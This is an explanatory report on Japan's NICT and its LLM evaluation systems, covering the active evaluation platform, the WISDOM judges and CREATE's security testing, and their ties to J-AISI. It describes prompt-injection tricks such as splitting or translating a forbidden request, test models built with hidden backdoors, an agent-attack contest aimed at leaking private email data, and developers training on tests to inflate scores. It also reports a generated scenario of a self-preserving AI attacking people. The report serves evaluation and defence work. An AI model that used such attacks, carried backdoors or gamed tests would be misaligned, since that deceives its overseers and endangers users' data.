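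The companies struggled most to judge how much testing was enough. Testing a model alone misses faults in the documents it searches or the permissions it has, but testing the whole system can become too expensive. They also struggled to keep their test questions up to date as models and attacks changed. Among other things, they wanted public bodies to provide more Japanese test data that reflects conditions in Japan. NICT's text collection would make it well placed to help. The task force left detailed plans for the tool until fiscal 2026.

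## NICT's own evaluation systems and J-AISI's use of them

The companies on J-AISI's task force had trouble keeping their test questions up to date. The active evaluation platform, which NICT is developing mainly with companies, could help. It writes test questions for an LLM, judges the answers and keeps renewing the questions. J-AISI has discussed the platform, but there is no public sign that J-AISI has adopted it.

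### Why fixed tests stop working

Most safety tests ask a model a prepared list of questions and score its answers. A developer who trains the model on the same list can raise the score without making the model much safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to one in five questions about fraud, so it fails about 20 of the 100 fraud questions in a public test. If its developer trains it on good answers to those 100, it may pass them all and still fail nearly one in five of the fraud questions that real users ask. This can also happen by accident, when a public test ends up in the web text that developers collect for training.

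A fixed list also goes out of date, as NICT and its partners argued when they announced their plans in October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026), they cited the new ways people find to misuse AI every day and changes in Japanese society. They were also concerned that foreign models were spreading in Japan without enough testing from a Japanese point of view.

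J-AISI's benchmark project, now called JAI-Trust, is trying a different remedy by keeping the questions secret. In its prototype, the user runs a small program next to the model. The program fetches one question at a time from a server, puts it to the model and sends back the answer. The server scores the answers but reveals only the overall result. The design also mixes in dummy questions so that users can't tell which ones count. According to J-AISI slides, by May 2026 the group had tried the prototype on two models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The trial used NII's existing AnswerCarefully dataset, so it tested the software more than the secrecy of the questions.

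| Approach | Defence against training on the test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI's open-source tool | None, since the questions are public | Developers can tune a model to pass |
| JAI-Trust's prototype | The server hides the scoring and most of the test | Outsiders cannot easily check that the test is fair |
| NICT's platform | It keeps writing new questions | Scores from different dates are hard to compare |

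The last drawback makes it harder to choose between models. A model tested in June answers different questions from one tested in December, and the December set may be harder. NICT could reduce the problem by retesting both models on the same new set.

### How the platform works

Kentaro Torisawa (鳥澤) of NICT explained the platform's design in *NICTの能動的評価基盤について* (2026). When a new LLM appears, the platform generates a large number of risky prompts and sends them to the model. It then checks the answers for faults such as discrimination, encouragement of crime, falsehoods and one-sided views. Finally, it produces training data to correct the faults it finds. The developer can retrain the model on this data and test it again with new prompts.

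Writing good prompts is probably the hardest step. An LLM on its own tends to produce the most probable text, which Torisawa roughly equates with commonplace text, so it is poor at coming up with dangers that nobody has described. NICT's solution is to connect several LLMs with WISDOM X, its web-based question-answering system, so that each can supply ideas to the others.

In one example Torisawa gave, the system generated a scenario in which AI causes society to collapse because the AI has acquired human-like emotions. When the system was asked why, its output was that AI would want to preserve itself and would attack people. This is a common science fiction idea, so the example is weak evidence that the method can find risks people would miss.

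In another demonstration, NICT asked its own LLM to describe the risks of foreign LLMs and an automatic way to deal with them. The model listed a loss of cultural identity, a loss of political influence and risks to national security. It then proposed a cycle of evaluating a foreign model's output, correcting it and retraining the model, much like the platform's own. But Torisawa explained that his team had put hints in the prompt, telling the model to consider search-based question answering and the OODA loop, a military theory of decision-making. This supports his view that LLMs do better when something else supplies ideas, but it also means that people did some of the thinking the platform is supposed to do automatically.

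NICT built the LLM in the demonstration, which has 208 billion parameters, as part of the work on the platform. NICT trained it from scratch on 12 terabytes of Japanese text, including artificial text from the AI developer Preferred Networks, according to NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*. NICT has also prepared a new dataset of 44.3 terabytes from 70 billion web pages. It is almost twice the size of the largest dataset in J-AISI's register.

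### WISDOM-AR and WISDOM-CE

By October 2026, NICT had early versions of two parts of the platform running, both of which combine WISDOM X with several AI models. NICT still has to connect them to the other parts.

WISDOM-AR looks for harmful answers. It generates risky questions in bulk, assesses whether each answer is abusive or would help someone commit a crime or cause a nuisance, and gives a reason for its assessment. In NICT's example, it requested a deceptive email in the name of an invented but authoritative-sounding organisation. A publicly available model produced text that could have been used for investment fraud, and WISDOM-AR marked the answer as likely to cause financial loss.

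WISDOM-CE checks an LLM's output for contradictions with a large number of web pages. NICT's example is Momotaro, a Japanese folk tale about a boy born from a peach who goes to fight ogres on the island of Onigashima, with a dog as one of his companions. A foreign LLM wrote a version that contradicted the dog's role as a companion, and WISDOM-CE detected the conflict.

WISDOM-CE probably works much like the fact-checking tool that NICT registered with J-AISI. For example, if an LLM wrote that the dog in the Momotaro story stayed at home, a search for Momotaro's companions would find many pages naming the dog, and the system would mark the sentence as a possible hallucination.

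Momotaro is an easy case because so many pages tell the same story. An accurate account of a rare regional version of a folk tale could conflict with most of the web. NICT sensibly calls the result a possible hallucination, which leaves the final decision to someone else. It also wants WISDOM-CE to detect bias, which is harder because a one-sided answer may contain no false statements, and a view that most web pages contradict is not necessarily biased.

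### When AI judges AI

NICT doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for either prototype. The Momotaro and fraud examples show that the systems can find a fault, but not how many faults they miss or how often they flag a good answer as faulty.

False alarms could be a serious problem if harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged answers would be harmful. JAI-Trust's group on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, has found that attacks succeed very rarely.

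In NICT's design, the platform turns the faults it finds into training data, so false alarms could also damage the model under test. If the platform mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the new data could teach the model to refuse reasonable requests.

An AI judge may also share the blind spots of the model it judges, and a web search will not correct a mistake that many pages repeat. NICT's parent ministry planned for people to inspect the AI judges regularly, according to The Star's *Japan plans to build an AI system*. These inspections are a useful safeguard, but their value depends on how many answers people check and how they choose them. Neither detail seems to be public.

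The evaluation platform's independence is also in question, because it could be used to evaluate its own developers' models. Preferred Networks used joint research with NICT to build an LLM called PLaMo 3.0 Prime, which the cloud company Sakura Internet offers to its customers. Preferred Networks plans to develop a successor and build it into the platform, while Sakura is considering using the platform to test the models it sells access to. Satoshi Sekine (関根, 2026) argued in *JAI-Trust* that it is difficult, or even dishonest, for an organisation to evaluate its own model. He leads JAI-Trust, and this was one of his reasons for building a benchmark with a wider community.

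NICT has no obvious commercial stake in the results, and Torisawa reported that many Japanese companies wanted a third party to evaluate LLMs. But NICT is less independent when it tests a model it helped to build. On 27 October 2026 Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3.1 Prime, which is based on a model from the joint research, and NICT also supported its safety evaluation. J-AISI could make such evaluations somewhat more independent by running the platform itself or having its own staff check a sample of the judgements.

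### J-AISI's interest in the platform

On 18 September 2025, before J-AISI had been publicly linked to NICT's evaluation platform, NICT signed a basic agreement on developing Japanese AI with its commercial partners, Preferred Networks and Sakura. The agreement included a plan to study and test the platform's commercial use.

Late in 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun reported, in a story The Star carried in English, that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications planned to have NICT develop a system for evaluating other AI models. Development was to begin as early as spring 2026, with a prototype within the fiscal year. The ministry was "also considering" using the system at J-AISI. This possibility, described by unnamed government sources, is the most direct public link between J-AISI and the system.

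The ministry expected to base the evaluation on seven questions. Four covered discrimination and private information, crime, misinformation, and balance, which fit easily into J-AISI's existing perspectives. The other three were whether an answer is deceptive, whether the model can respond to unforeseen risks, and whether the content is in keeping with Japanese culture.

The question about culture goes beyond J-AISI's perspectives. Officials were worried that some Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's position on territorial disputes and that models trained mainly on English tend to give answers based on Western values. The ministry wanted to identify models that are reliable by Japanese standards and urge companies and public bodies to prefer them. It planned to ask sociologists and legal scholars to help with the details. If J-AISI used the system for this purpose, it would have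 to decide what counts as a Japanese answer, which is more contentious than deciding whether an email is fraudulent.

In February 2026, NICT began separate research on LLM safety with another company, SB Intuitions (NICT, 2026). NICT contributes language data and expertise in safety technology.

Torisawa gave his talk on 21 May 2026, at a meeting where JAI-Trust presented its first half-year of work. About 60 people had attended the project's launch, and its online workspace had 122 active members by May. JAI-Trust had moved under J-AISI's name that spring, so NICT was now presenting its ideas at a J-AISI event. Torisawa's slides listed Preferred Networks, Sakura and the broadcaster NHK as partners, but not J-AISI.

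Murakami also spoke at the meeting. Her slides for J-AISI set out a plan for the institute to run its own AI evaluations, as its British counterpart does, with JAI-Trust's benchmark as the foundation. The slides left out NICT's platform, which could complement the benchmark by searching for new weaknesses. JAI-Trust could then turn the important ones into hidden questions that are the same for every model.

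NICT also has a small part in JAI-Trust. Nobody from NICT leads any of the project's ten groups, but a NICT researcher named Imai (今井) was one of eleven members of the evaluation platform group. Imai advised the group to set priorities early because its resources were uncertain, and thought it had far too few people. In some informal notes, Imai also asked whether the group should specialise in protecting Japanese culture and thought, an idea close to the ministry's. Imai had no task on the group's list of assignments for May. Even so, Imai's membership is the clearest public example of a NICT researcher contributing to evaluation work that J-AISI now runs.

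NICT, Preferred Networks and Sakura announced the next stage on 14 October 2026. NICT would improve the platform and supply the technology to Sakura, which aims to begin operating it in fiscal 2027. Sakura would first try it on its AI Engine, a service that gives companies access to Japanese and foreign LLMs, and check whether the judgements are sound. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that the partners had not said which models they would test, how often, or how much of the results they would publish.

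Sakura is therefore the announced operator. J-AISI has no role in the published division of work, and its use of the platform remains a possibility that the ministry raised in 2025. The two bodies may be discussing it privately, for example through the Steering Committee.

In the budget requests that the Cabinet Office compiled in September 2026, the ministry requested about 46 billion yen for the platform in fiscal 2027. That is around five times J-AISI's 8.8 billion yen share of the earlier supplementary budget. The amount is not final, because the government reviews such requests when it draws up the budget at the end of the year.

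Computers may account for much of the cost. In a procurement notice of 18 March 2026, NICT asked suppliers for information about a system with at least 560 graphics processors for training AI models, separate machines for running AI models, and 100 pebibytes of storage. Delivery would begin in April 2027 at the earliest. NICT would use the equipment both for evaluation and to prepare training text for companies. J-AISI could still gain access to far more computing power through NICT than its own budget is likely to buy.

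### Security testing at CREATE

NICT has a second evaluation system at CREATE, an AI security research centre it set up in February 2025. CREATE concentrates on whether an attacker can make a model misbehave, while Torisawa's platform mainly tests whether an LLM's answers are harmful or false.

CREATE's Takeshi Takahashi described the system in slides published by NICT's parent ministry. The system runs sets of test prompts against commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude and open ones such as Llama and DeepSeek. Takahashi's team took the system's six criteria (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics) from TrustLLM, an existing benchmark. One set of prompts tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that gets a model to ignore its instructions. The attacker might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or translate it into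 another language.

The team built its trial version on Purple Llama, a collection of security tools from Meta. Purple Llama worked with paid online services, so the team extended it to models running on its own computers. This lets the team test models it has altered, and it was preparing some with hidden backdoors and others with added safeguards. These should be a good check on the tests themselves, because tests that miss a backdoor the team knows about need more work.

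CREATE has the same shortage of Japanese data as the companies on J-AISI's task force. Takahashi found almost no open Japanese datasets for attacks such as prompt injection. His team could translate English prompts, generate new ones with AI, or run an LLM and collect the attacks users try on it. For the time being, the team relied on open datasets, so developers could also train on its tests.

NICT showed the system at the Interop Tokyo trade fair in June 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *NICT、タチコマが育つ「WarpDrive」新機能やLLMの「AIセキュリティ評価基盤」などを展示* (2026). CREATE has since turned to AI agents. It plans to hold a contest near Washington on 16 and 17 December 2026 with MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026). Teams will have 24 hours to attack an agent that can read and send email, manage a calendar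 and look up contacts. They might send it a message that tricks it into forwarding private information. NICT will use the successful attacks in its research on evaluation and defence, and the organisers may publish a report.

J-AISI has no announced role in the contest or in CREATE's testing system. The closest link between them is the ministry, which published Takahashi's slides and has used J-AISI's paper on attacks against AI. The contest could still be useful to J-AISI, whose red-teaming guide does not yet give detailed advice on agents.
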